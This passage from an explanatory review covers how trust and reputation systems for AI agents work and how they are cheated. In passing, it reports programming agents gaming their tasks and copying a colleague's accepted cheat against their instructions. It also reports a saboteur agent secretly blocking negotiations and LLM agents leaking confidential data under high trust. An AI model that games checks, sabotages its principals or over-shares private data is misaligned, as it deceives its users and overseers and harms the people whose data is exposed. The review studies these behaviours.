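where the result is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. If a past question points in exactly the same direction as the new one, its result counts in full. With a similarity of 0.5 it counts a quarter, and with a similarity of 0 not at all. Σ-Mem also records which peers tend to be right or wrong together, since agreement between two peers that make the same mistakes is weak evidence.

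Feng and colleagues tested whether the central model could adapt by changing which peer was reliable in 2,685 tasks. In one version, the history was split evenly between the original pattern and the new one. In another, 90 per cent of it supported the new pattern. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which five central models picked a correct answer.

| Central model | Even split, no record | Even split, with Σ-Mem | 90% new pattern, no record | 90% new pattern, with Σ-Mem |
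| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 52.9 | 56.4 | 46.2 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.6 | 63.6 | 67.9 | 73.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.7 | 63.8 | 66.1 | 69.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 66.2 | 63.2 | 63.9 | 75.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 68.9 | 66.0 | 71.0 | 77.0 |

The record helped most where the new pattern was clear and the central model was weak. Without it, the smallest model chose the same peer for 1,830 of the 2,685 tasks even when that peer had become unreliable. With the record, it chose that peer only 81 times. But when the history was evenly mixed, the record looked like guidance even though the evidence was ambiguous, and four of the five models did worse with it than without it. Feng and colleagues argue that the memory accurately reflected that ambiguity.

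On six unaltered sets of questions from other fields, the gains were smaller. Choosing a peer from its record, without looking at any of the answers, gave about 60.7 per cent correct. A majority vote among the peers gave 59.1 per cent, always using the best single peer gave 57.5 and choosing at random gave 54.9. Choosing peers by subject could have added little, since even knowing in advance which peer was best on each part of the test would have given only 60.8 per cent.

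These results come from small models and from questions with a definite right answer. Σ-Mem also depends on one central model that sees every result, and on someone who can mark the answers. Accuracy fell when it received only some of the marks. Agents from different owners would not have the central record, and often would not have reliable marks either.

### Agents that change overnight

All of these methods depend on an agent's past behavior being some guide to its future behavior. Dignum and Dignum doubt that this holds for language models. They describe an agent that books flights to a conference and chooses a return flight after the last session. The next time, it books the return flight for the morning of the last day because the ticket is on sale.

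A trust model can handle such inconsistency. If the agent makes this mistake at random on one trip in ten, the beta estimate will approach 0.9, which is what a customer needs to know. The estimate fails when the probability of a mistake changes. An owner can replace an agent's model or rewrite its instructions in minutes, while the agent keeps its name and record.

Suppose an agent has completed 980 of 1,000 tasks successfully, and an update then reduces its success rate to 50 per cent. After 20 more tasks and ten failures, the undiscounted estimate is still 0.97. With a discount factor of 0.9, it is about 0.55, close to the true rate, but customers have suffered ten failures either way. If the company behind a popular language model updates it, the records of thousands of agents may go out of date at once. Witnesses don't help much in that case, because their reports also describe the old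 version.

A better approach would be to attach the record to a particular version of the model and its instructions. When either changes, other agents could start again from 0.5, or keep a small part of the old record in case the update was minor. If they kept 2 per cent of it in this example, the estimate would start at 0.94 and fall to 0.73 after the same 20 tasks. But they need to know about the change, and an owner may prefer not to announce it. An owner whose agent has a bad record may instead be tempted to claim that the agent is new.

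An agent's record can be misleading when the agent moves to a different setting, even if the agent itself stays the same. An observer who had watched 100 of Vaid's programming agents working alone, where 7 per cent cheated, would have estimated the chance of honest work at 94/102, or 0.92. Among agents in teams who had seen a colleague's cheat accepted, the chance of honest work was 0.06. Both settings used the same kind of task, so sorting past results only by type of task would not have revealed the difference.

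## When does reputation make self-interested agents behave well?

Trust scores help an agent choose its partners, and they can also change how those partners behave. A courier that knows customers will check its record has a reason to deliver on time even if it cares only about profit. This works only if the courier would lose more in future business by cheating than it would gain today.

### The price of a good name

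Suppose a good name earns the courier an extra v in every period, through higher fees or more customers. It can keep one valuable parcel and gain g, but customers find out and never pay extra again. The courier gives the next period's income a weight of δ, between 0 and 1, relative to today's. This weight reflects both its impatience and the chance that it will still be in business. The lost income is then worth

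δv + δ²v + δ³v + … = δv/(1 − δ)

A seller does better by staying honest if g ≤ δv/(1 − δ), or equivalently δ ≥ g/(g + v). Here g is the one-time gain from cheating, v is the profit the seller loses in each later period if customers notice, and δ is the present value of one unit of profit next period. With g = 10 and v = 1, δ must be at least 10/11, or about 0.91. If customers notice cheating only half the time, the expected loss is half as large and δ must be at least 20/21, or about 0.95.

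If δ is simply the chance that business continues for another period, then δ/(1 − δ) is the average number of periods still to come. The table uses this average to show how long a future the courier needs when v = 1.

| Gain from cheating | How often customers notice | Smallest δ | Average future periods needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | Always | 0.91 | 10 |
| 10 | Half the time | 0.95 | 20 |
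| 10 | One time in ten | 0.99 | 100 |
| 100 | Always | 0.99 | 100 |

The last row matters because the condition has to hold for the most tempting parcel, not the average one. The condition also assumes that customers never forgive. If they started paying extra again after nine periods, the courier would lose at most 9, and honesty would not be the more profitable choice, however patient the courier was. A trust score that quickly discounts old behavior tracks changing agents better, but it weakens their incentive to behave well.

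### Last deals and short-lived agents

A courier that knows which delivery is its last loses nothing by cheating on it. With g = 10 and v = 1, it gains by cheating on any of the last ten, because fewer than ten periods remain afterwards. Customers who foresee this will not pay extra during those ten deliveries. The courier then loses nothing by cheating on the delivery before those ten, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier delivery, back to the first.

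This unravelling happens only if everyone knows which delivery will be the last. If there is always a 95 per cent chance of another delivery, no delivery is certain to be the last, and honesty can remain in an agent's interest throughout.

Many AI agents are short-lived by design, since an owner can start one for a single task and then shut it down. An agent with an average of four dealings left has a δ of 0.8, so honesty is in its interest only when cheating would gain it 4 or less. An agent that can return under a new name may have even less to lose by cheating.

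### Helping strangers

Reputation can work even if the courier serves different customers each time. *How Effective Are Electronic Reputation Mechanisms?* (Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels, 2004) describes two ways that traditional business communities build trust: satisfied partners come back, and word of mouth reaches potential partners. Where agents rarely meet twice, only word of mouth is available.

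Biologists and economists study this question as indirect reciprocity, in which strangers help those known to help others. In the standard model, a donor can give up an amount c so that a recipient gains a larger amount b. *Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions* (Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak, 2015) reports that people in experiments do help those who help others.

In 1998, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund worked out when such helping can survive. Suppose everyone helps anyone not known to be a defector, someone who never helps. Each agent gives once and receives once per round, so it earns b − c. A lone defector pays nothing and gets help only from donors who don't know its record. If donors know a partner's record with probability q, the defector earns (1 − q)b on average. Helping pays better if

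b − c > (1 − q)b, or q > c/b

If helping takes 1 unit from the donor and gives the recipient 5, donors need to know their partners' records more than 20 per cent of the time for cooperation to be stable. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* likens this condition to Hamilton's rule in biology, under which animals help relatives that are closely enough related. Knowledge of the partner's record takes the place of relatedness.

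### When opinions differ

This calculation assumes that everyone who knows a record interprets it the same way. But a donor that refuses to help a defector can look like a defector itself. Theorists have studied norms under which a donor's reputation also depends on the recipient's. Under a norm called stern judging, for example, a donor earns a good reputation by helping a recipient with a good reputation or refusing one with a bad reputation, and a bad reputation by doing the opposite.

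Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa identified eight norms, now called the "leading eight", that can keep cooperation stable. Their model treats reputations as public. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* explains that, in effect, a central authority assigns each reputation and the whole population adopts it. A group without central control may have no such authority.

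*Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) models agents that each keep their own opinions of the others. In the main simulations, 50 agents could follow one of the eight norms, always help or never help, and they tended to copy whoever earned more. Helping lowered the helper's payoff by 1 and raised the recipient's by 5. Each bystander saw an interaction with probability 0.9 and misread what they saw 5 per cent of the time.

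Four of the norms, including stern judging, prevailed less than 1 per cent of the time, and defectors took over. Agents that followed a fifth norm came to see everyone as bad and helped nobody. The most successful norm, consistent standing, prevailed 89 per cent of the time, but even then the average rate of cooperation rarely exceeded 65 per cent. Information was plentiful in these simulations, since the chance of seeing an interaction was 90 per cent, far above the 20 per cent that Nowak and Sigmund's condition requires.

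The trouble arises because one mistake leads to others. Suppose Alice wrongly believes that Bob is bad and refuses to help him. Observers who think well of Bob then think badly of Alice. If Carol later refuses to help Alice, those observers approve, while anyone who missed Alice's refusal thinks badly of Carol. Under stern judging, opinions eventually become random.

Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, proved that no cooperative norm is evolutionarily stable when individuals' opinions are statistically independent. In that case, Alice's opinion of Bob tells her nothing about what an observer thinks of him, so it cannot help her protect her own name. What matters is the average reward for helping:

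Reward = (extra chance of receiving help with a good name) × (extra chance of a good name from helping)

Alice does best to help everyone if b times this reward exceeds c, and to help nobody if it is less than c. If the two are equal, every strategy earns the same. She never does better by distinguishing between good and bad recipients. Under stern judging with random opinions, the reward is zero because helping Bob impresses the half of observers who think he is good and offends the other half.

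The proof does not rule out a stable mixture of several strategies. Opinions in real groups are also rarely independent, and Murase and Hilbe found that gossip and shared observation make cooperation easier by aligning opinions. Scoring agents on a finer scale than just "good" and "bad" helps too. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* found that, in simulations with such scores, four of the eight norms achieved cooperation rates well above 75 per cent, even with 10 per cent noise.

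If opinions remain unreliable, agents may stop using them. *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity* (Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) cites two studies in which players tended to ignore outside information once others could falsify it. Players then have only their own experience, which helps little with strangers.

### What an established name earns on eBay

The online marketplace eBay keeps a shared record of its users' ratings. In the early 2000s, buyers usually paid before the seller shipped, and afterwards the two could rate each other as positive, neutral or negative.

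Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, measured what a seller's good record was worth. Most earlier research had compared different sellers, but a seller with better ratings may also write better listings or offer better goods. Their experiment avoided this problem by using the same seller throughout. John Swanson, one of the researchers and an established eBay dealer, prepared matched pairs of vintage postcard lots. In each pair, one lot was randomly assigned to his usual identity and the other to a new one.

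Buyers were willing to pay the established identity a premium of 8.1 per cent of the selling price. A seller who takes the money and ships nothing gains at most the value of the item. If cheating cost the seller the whole premium on all later sales, the loss would outweigh that gain after about 12 sales of similar size (1/0.081). The premium could therefore keep a regular dealer honest, but not someone with only a few items to sell.

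One bad rating may cost much less than the whole premium. In a second experiment, one or two negative ratings did not affect what buyers would pay relatively new sellers, though these sellers had little reputation to lose. In a separate comparison of coin sales, a third negative rating reduced the price by 11 per cent, but some other studies found no effect.

Reputation can deter cheating only if the cheating shows up in the ratings. Resnick and Zeckhauser found that about half of buyers left feedback, even though they gained nothing from it, and that sellers received negative ratings only 1 per cent of the time. Most sellers may have been honest, but buyers also had a reason not to complain, because a seller could rate them badly in return.

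Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2013), in *Engineering Trust*, concluded that this kind of reciprocity distorts ratings and makes a market less trusting and less efficient. In their laboratory markets, changing how feedback flowed through the system made ratings more accurate and increased trust. Many sites let traders withdraw negative ratings to encourage them to settle disputes. But when the same researchers tested this option in *Conflict Resolution vs. Conflict Escalation in Online Markets* (2015), traders distorted their ratings strategically, and both trust and trustworthiness fell.

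### Programs that learn to protect their names

Experiments with learning programs can test whether seeing reputations is enough to make an agent behave well, or whether its own reputation must affect its reward. In *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2025) trained 400 agents on a grid, each dealing with four neighbours. The agents learned when to cooperate and how to rate their neighbours.

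Their main test was the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each player scored 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. In the milder version, a defector scored 1.1 against a cooperator, who lost 0.1. In the harsher version, the defector scored 1.3 and the cooperator lost 0.3. The table shows how often the agents cooperated after training.

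| What agents had | Milder version | Harsher version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neighbours' past actions only | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Reputations they could see | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Reputations that also affected their reward | 1.00 | 0.98 |

In the last row, the researchers multiplied part of each agent's payoff by its reputation, a number from 0 to 1. When agents had little to gain from defecting, seeing reputations was enough to make them cooperate. When they had more to gain, they cooperated only if training also rewarded them for having a good reputation.

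*Gossip Agents* (Wu, 2026) studied how widely agents need to share opinions. In one game, 15 agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma in randomly changing groups of five. They cooperated in about 95 per cent of rounds with reputation and consistently defected without it. How widely they shared opinions made little difference, possibly because each agent soon met most of the others anyway.

Sharing opinions mattered more in a game called Harvest, where ten agents gathered apples that grew back only if some remained nearby. Without reputation, the agents stripped the trees and collected about 50 apples each. With reputation, they each collected more than 110. The more widely they shared opinions, the more they collected, but sharing with everyone also made the harvest less equal. Agents could temporarily remove each other from the game, and Wu suggests that everyone may have targeted agents with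 bad reputations.

Wu's agents were also rewarded directly for having a good reputation. The training reward added each agent's reputation, from −1 to 1, to its payoff. The best reputation was worth 2 points more per round than the worst, while defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma gained only 1. The agents always gossiped truthfully. These results show that learning programs can find cooperative strategies when a good reputation is rewarded, but not that the reward would be large enough in a real market.

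### Language models with reputations

Language-model agents can respond to reputation without a special reward. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes RepuNet, a system for 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini. Some agents were told to favour the common good and others to favour themselves. After each encounter, an agent used a written description and a score to record how it saw its partner and how others probably saw the agent itself. It could then gossip and decide whether to keep dealing with that partner.

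The researchers tested the system in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a voluntary energy-saving programme and an investment game in which the person holding the money could break a promise. The table gives average cooperation rates over the last five rounds of five runs.

| Version | Prisoner's Dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full system | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| No gossip | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
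| Gossip but no reputations | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Neither | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

Gossip added little once agents kept track of reputations. It was also unusually positive, at about 90 per cent in the energy-saving scenario. Agents with good reputations formed clusters and cut off those with bad ones, so defecting had consequences. But the system also repeatedly prompted agents to consider how others saw them, and that alone might encourage a language model to cooperate. None of the four versions separates these two explanations for cooperation.

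*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, October 2026) found that accurate opinions of other agents are not always enough. In the study, five language-model agents negotiated 20 projects in sequence. Each deal covered five issues and needed four of the five votes. One agent secretly wanted every negotiation to fail. The other four could always have passed a deal acceptable to them all, but only if they all voted for it.

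After each negotiation, the agents scored each other, in some versions using the beta reputation system. By the fifth negotiation, the honest agents in the main setting ranked the saboteur least trustworthy in 82.5 to 100 per cent of their assessments. But giving agents the scores without advice on how to use them did not significantly increase the number of deals. The table shows results for agents running on Grok 4.1 Fast in a second setting, where only one honest agent was a hard bargainer.

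| What agents received | Negotiations that ended in a deal |
| --- | --- |
| No scores | 45.5% |
| Beta scores | 35.5% |
| Advice, with every score fixed at 0.5 | 49.0% |
| Advice, with random scores | 55.5% |
| Advice, with the beta scores from the second row | 66.0% |
| Advice, with newly formed beta scores | 68.5% |

The fifth row is the most informative, because agents with the same scores reached far more deals once they had advice on using them in proposals and votes. The advice helped less without accurate scores. The benefit also depended on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its best scoring method, identified the saboteur at least as well as Grok did, but its largest gain in the second setting was 16 points, compared with 23 for Grok.

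The agents' reasoning suggests why deals failed. Some rejected a good offer from a partner they trusted because they hoped for a better one. Others expected the saboteur to vote no and concluded that the deal was already lost. They were wrong, because one certain "no" made every honest vote decisive.

Reputation also gave the saboteur no reason to change. It wanted no deals, so its v in the repeated-dealing condition was zero. It lost nothing when the others distrusted it, and they had no way to exclude it.

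### Does the agent care, or only its owner?

The programs trained on a grid cared about reputation in a definite sense, because it was part of what their training maximised. When a language-model agent in commercial use loses a customer, the loss does not by itself change the agent's underlying model, and the agent may no longer exist by then. Its training or instructions may still make it act as if its reputation mattered, as the RepuNet agents perhaps did, but this is a learned habit that may not hold under different instructions.

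When cheating damages a reputation, the owner loses income. Owners usually outlast their agents, so honesty can pay for a company even when each of its agents handles only one task. A shared name strengthens this incentive. Suppose 100 agents trade under one name that earns 1 per period for each of them, and one agent could gain 10 by cheating but would ruin the name for all of them. Honesty then pays for the owner whenever δ is at least 10/110, or 0.09. But if the owner has all 100 cheat at once, the gain is 1,000 and the threshold returns to 0.91.

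These calculations concern cheating that the owner chooses. An owner with a valuable reputation has good reason not to order cheating and to test its agents carefully, but it cannot give its agents the same incentive. Vaid's programming agents copied a colleague's cheat after it was accepted, although their instructions forbade it, and a threat to their owner's income might not have stopped them.

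Reputation can improve a market even if no agent cares about its own reputation, because customers can take their business elsewhere. Resnick and colleagues note that reputation systems also discourage less reliable traders from joining. This selection works even if agents don't plan ahead, but customers need alternatives and a record that describes the agent they are about to hire.

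## How are reputation systems cheated, and what do the defences cost?

Customers can choose agents by reputation only if the records are accurate, and the owner of an agent with a bad record has good reason to tamper with it. The owner can invent reports, give the agent a new name, or pick jobs so that even honest reports mislead. There are defences against all of these, but most either burden honest newcomers or give someone the power to decide whose reports count.

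### Five ways to cheat

Suppose a courier has two good reports and eight bad ones. The beta estimate, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, is (2 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 0.25. If the courier's owner invents thirty good reports, the estimate rises to (32 + 1)/(40 + 2) = 0.79. The owner can also invent bad reports about a rival to lower its estimate.

| | Good reports | Bad reports | Estimate |
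| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Courier's true record | 2 | 8 | 0.25 |
| With thirty invented good reports | 32 | 8 | 0.79 |
| Under a new name | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Under a new name, with thirty invented good reports | 30 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Honest rival's true record | 8 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Rival with thirty invented bad reports | 8 | 32 | 0.21 |

If the system accepts only one report per customer, the owner can register thirty agents as customers to submit thirty reports. This is a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many agents to gain influence. Besides distorting ratings, such an attack could let one party supply the whole committed minority needed to overturn a convention.

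The third row of the table shows whitewashing, in which an agent drops a bad reputation by returning under a new identity. This doubles the courier's estimate without any false reports. Under the beta formula, any agent with more bad reports than good ones gains by whitewashing.

A courier can also earn a good reputation on small jobs and then cheat on a large one. Suppose it delivers 49 paperbacks worth $10 each and then steals a $1,000 watch. Its estimated reliability is 50/51 = 0.98 before the theft and 50/52 = 0.96 after it. Weighting each report by the value of the job would lower the estimate after the theft to 491/1,492 = 0.33, but the watch's owner would still have had no warning, because every earlier report was good. If customers counted only deliveries of similar value, the courier would score 0.5 for watches before the theft, but so would every honest courier that had never carried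 one.

The fifth method is to accept only easy tasks, which *Intelligent AI Delegation* identifies as a way to inflate a reputation. Suppose agent A succeeds at 95 per cent of easy tasks and 60 per cent of hard ones, while agent B succeeds at 98 and 70 per cent. If A takes only easy tasks and B takes four hard tasks for every easy one, A's overall success rate is 95 per cent and B's is about 76. A looks much better, although B is better at both kinds of task and every report is true. Separate records for easy and hard tasks would solve this, but someone would have to classify the tasks by difficulty, and each record would contain less evidence.

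### Why identities are hard to limit

Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* studies networks whose members know each other only through messages. A member sees identities, such as names or cryptographic keys, but cannot see how many separate parties are behind them. Without a trusted agency to certify newcomers, a member can either test them itself or rely on members it has already accepted. Douceur proved that both methods let false identities in.

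To test whether two identities belong to different parties, a member must set a task that one party could not do twice. For example, it might send each identity a puzzle that takes an ordinary computer one minute to solve. An attacker with 100 times the computing power can solve 100 puzzles in that minute and gain 100 identities. The member must also test everyone at the same time. Otherwise, even an attacker with an ordinary computer can solve the puzzles one after another and gain 1,440 identities a day.

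Testing storage works slightly better. A member can ask newcomers to store a large file and keep checking that they still have it, so an attacker cannot reuse the same disk space for the next identity. But the file has to fill most of the newcomer's disk, which leaves an honest newcomer little room for useful work.

If members accept anyone whom five existing members vouch for, an attacker that gets five identities accepted can use them to vouch for any number of others. Members would also have to coordinate their tests. Otherwise, in a network of 1,000 honest members, an attacker with one ordinary computer could take the test under a different name with each group of five and end up with 200 identities.

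These methods can therefore limit false identities only if all parties have nearly equal resources, everyone tests everyone at the same time, and each identity needs more members to vouch for it than there are dishonest members. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic in a large network. They are no more realistic for AI agents, whose owners range from hobbyists with a laptop to companies with data centres.

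Some systems that appear to have no central authority depend on one indirectly. Douceur's example is a storage network that identified members partly by their internet addresses, and so relied on the organisation that allocates them. A change in how computers obtain addresses could have weakened the network's security even if its software stayed the same.

### Whose opinion counts?

A network that cannot keep false identities out cannot use a symmetric reputation function to cancel their effect, as Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*. The only exceptions are trivial functions, such as one that gives every agent the same score. A function is symmetric, as Traupman explains, if relabelling the agents leaves the reputations unchanged, so an agent's score depends only on the pattern of reports and not on who made them.

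An attacker can cheat a symmetric reputation function, one that scores agents only by the pattern of reports, by copying the whole network. It creates a false identity for every real agent and has these identities report on each other exactly as the real agents do. Each copy then gets the same score as its original, so the attacker controls an identity that ties for first place. A beta estimate that pools everyone's reports is symmetric, and so is EigenTrust without its pre-trusted agents.

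Asymmetric functions instead measure trust from a particular starting point, usually the agent that is asking. One such measure is maximum flow, which treats trust like water in pipes of limited width. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) gives an example in which honest agents have only two links to an attacker's identities, each with a capacity of 10. Even if the attacker creates thousands of identities and links them to each other with capacities of 1,000, at most 20 units of trust can reach them, because all of it must pass through the first two links.

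A customer that used maximum flow would ignore the courier's thirty invented reports if no chain of trust led from the customer to the people who supposedly made them. It would also ignore thirty honest reports from strangers, and an honest newcomer would score zero until someone gave it some trust.

Another drawback of personal scores is that different customers see different reputations for the same courier. Murase and Hilbe's work on indirect reciprocity suggests that agents have less reason to protect their reputations when others disagree about them. A shared starting point, such as EigenTrust's pre-trusted agents, keeps opinions aligned, but someone has to choose it.

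Cheng and Friedman showed that certain asymmetric functions resist Sybil attacks, but asymmetry alone is not enough. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues later proposed stronger requirements for networks whose members do work for each other, in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (2021).

### What newcomers pay

A reputation system can discourage whitewashing by treating all newcomers badly, because cheats who return under new names then get the same treatment. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, analysed a game in which strangers meet at random, can change their names, and occasionally make mistakes. Much cooperation is possible if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established players. Friedman and Resnick proved that, with many players, no other equilibrium achieves significantly more cooperation.

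The beta formula shows how much honest newcomers may have to do to earn trust. Suppose the formula adds nine imaginary failures instead of one. A stranger then scores 1/10 = 0.10, and the courier's old record scores 3/20 = 0.15, so the courier no longer gains by taking a new name. But an honest newcomer needs 26 successes in a row to reach 0.75, compared with two under the original formula.

Newcomers must also wait long enough for a good reputation to cancel out the gain from cheating and starting again under a new name. If a courier gains 10 by cheating and a good name earns it 1 extra per period, rebuilding a reputation must take at least ten periods, and every honest newcomer has to wait just as long.

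Friedman and Resnick also considered charging for names. Newcomers who have paid a fee can be trusted immediately, because a cheat would have to pay again for each new name. But the fee also excludes anyone who expects to earn less than the fee. A fee of 10 would exclude an agent that earns 1 from each of four jobs and then shuts down, unless its owner could use the same name for later agents.

Their other remedy was to give each participant one free name that it cannot replace. The name doesn't have to reveal who the participant is, but someone has to make sure nobody gets two.

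### Verified identities and signed credentials

A reputation system can also draw on evidence other than ratings. According to *Trust Without Trusting* (2026), Hu and Rong (2025) compare six kinds of trust model for AI agents: brief, claim, proof, stake, reputation and constraint. A brief is a statement that others can verify, and a claim is what an agent states about itself. Proof relies on cryptography or other technical checks, stake relies on a deposit that an agent can lose, and constraint limits what an agent can do. Most current proposals combine reputation with one or more of the other five.

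Verified identity is the most direct defence against Sybil attacks. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes trusted certification as the only approach that could eliminate these attacks. Certification needs a central authority that gives each participant exactly one certificate. In practice, this usually means a manual or in-person check, which is slow and expensive in a large system. The authority must also find and cancel lost or stolen certificates.

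Checking each AI agent's identity would achieve little, since an owner can start another agent in seconds. The authority has to check owners instead and limit how much influence each one has. On Moltbook, agents far outnumbered their owners, so one vote per owner could have given a very different result from one vote per agent. Owners would lose some privacy, and those without accepted documents would be excluded. Verifying identity also doesn't prevent collusion, because real customers can agree to lie.

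*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should include its operator, the version of its model or software, the tasks it may perform and evidence of its past behaviour, as well as its name. Recording the version would help with agents that change suddenly, but only if someone checks it.

A signed credential is a digitally signed statement, such as one from an auditor that has tested how an agent handles medical records. Customers can check who signed it and whether anyone has altered it without consulting a central database. The signature doesn't show that the audit was done well. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about public ledgers, which can preserve credentials and records but cannot show whether an agent's reasoning is correct or its information true.

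Attackers can also invent auditors and sign credentials themselves, so customers need a list of issuers to accept. The list spreads authority over several organisations instead of one, but it still shuts out an honest agent that none of them will certify. An agent can also present its favourable credentials and leave out the rest, as it can with references in FIRE.

### Deposits

A deposit makes cheating expensive even for an agent that has no future business to lose. The owner locks up some money and forfeits it if the agent cheats. An honest owner gets the deposit back, unlike an entry fee, and loses only the interest, which at 5 per cent is 5 a year on a deposit of 100.

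Deposits work against several attacks. If every identity needs its own deposit, thirty false customers require thirty deposits, and a courier that cheats and returns under a new name loses its old deposit. But the deposit has to cover everything the agent could steal before anyone reacts. A deposit of 20 deters a courier from stealing one parcel worth 10, but not from stealing 100 such parcels on the same day. Large deposits, like entry fees, favour rich owners.

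Someone must also decide when an owner forfeits the deposit. *Intelligent AI Delegation* distinguishes tasks that are easy to verify, such as mathematical proofs, from tasks that are hard to verify, such as open-ended research. Software can check a proof and release or keep the deposit automatically. For research, people or other agents have to judge the result, which makes them a new authority. If customers receive forfeited deposits, they have a reason to complain about good work. Destroying the money removes that reason, but competitors could still gain from false complaints.

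### A public ledger in use

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering and rating AI agents on blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain together. It went live on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026. Its identity registry gives each agent a permanent number, and its reputation registry collects ratings. A planned validation registry would record independent checks of agents' work, some backed by deposits.

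Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected all registrations and ratings on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
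| Reviewers flagged as likely Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing those reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of raising an agent's average above 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Faking a rating costs so little because anyone with a blockchain account can submit one, and opening an account requires no identity check or deposit. The only restriction is that an agent's owner or operator cannot rate it, but an owner can get around this by opening another account. The registry also has no fixed scale and returns a plain average. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero. Even if scores were capped at 100, one extra perfect rating would raise the typical agent's average above 90.

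Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts were first funded by the same source. A shared source does not prove that reviewers are connected, since unrelated customers of one cryptocurrency exchange can have the same first funder. But the largest groups also gave the same scores and labels to agent after agent, which looks more like automation than independent opinion. Among agents that also had other ratings, the flagged ratings raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

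So far there has been little to steal. The median agent on Base had received about $0.70 in payments, although that is about 259 times the cost of a fake rating. The study did not establish whether anyone lost money because of a fake rating. Registrations have kept growing, and Zhang and colleagues report more than 550,000 by October 2026, but in the May figures most registered identities were not working agents. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* cites research by Mafrur and Khusumanegara that reached a similar conclusion.

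ERC-8004 restores very little central authority, and the measurements fit Douceur's prediction of what happens without it. A public ledger stops people from secretly altering reports, but it protects false reports as well as true ones. The standard's designers expected outside services to filter the ratings. Xiong and colleagues found that the services meant to assess reviewers did not yet exist and nobody had deployed the validation registry on the three blockchains.

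They recommend several changes, each of which would help against some attacks. Using the median instead of the average would stop one absurd rating from deciding the result, but would not have stopped the courier's owner, who invented thirty of its forty reports. Requiring proof of payment would exclude reviewers who have never bought anything, but an owner could pay its own agent from another account and lose only the transaction fee. Limiting the influence of accounts with a common funder would make attacks take more work, although someone would have to decide which accounts to group together.

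AgentValve, which Zhang and colleagues propose, limits the damage from cheating instead of trying to recognise false ratings. A customer can pay a seller only if enough trust can flow between them, and the payment uses up that trust. A good report restores it, while a bad report makes the loss permanent. In the example with two links of 10, honest customers could therefore have at most 20 at risk with dishonest sellers at any time, however many identities those sellers had. A seller that built up trust on small jobs could still cheat on a large one, but only up to the amount of trust it had gained.

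Malicious customers could try to destroy trust between honest agents by making false complaints. But they must first gain trust by paying honest sellers, and each complaint uses up some of it. If routes can have at most four links, paying $100 lets them destroy up to $300 of trust between honest agents. Zhang and colleagues proved both limits, and attacks with up to 10,000 false identities stayed within them in tests.

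AgentValve's protection costs roughly $0.04 to $0.21 per common payment at current Ethereum prices, which is a lot for agents that sell services for a few cents. A new seller must also pay a fee for its first incoming link, which comes from a set of founding agents called TrustRoots that the design assumes are honest. No central operator has to approve each payment, but whoever selects the TrustRoots strongly influences who can enter the market.

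### Does more trust mean more exposure?

Within an organisation, trust often determines what an agent may see and do. *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) argues that greater trust helps agents work together but also makes them reveal more than they should.

In their experiments, one agent held confidential information and another asked for help. For example, a project manager might need the total cost of a team's salaries but not each person's pay. The researchers set the first agent's trust in the second to low, medium or high, and ran 1,488 conversations across 19 scenarios. The table shows how often, in the main set of tests, agents revealed more than the task required.

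| Model | Low trust | Medium trust | High trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 22% | 71% |

This could happen without the second agent being compromised, but if an attacker had taken it over, the attacker would have received all the excess information. Part of the effect was built into the experiment, because the trust setting was meant to relax the first agent's checks and let it give more detail.

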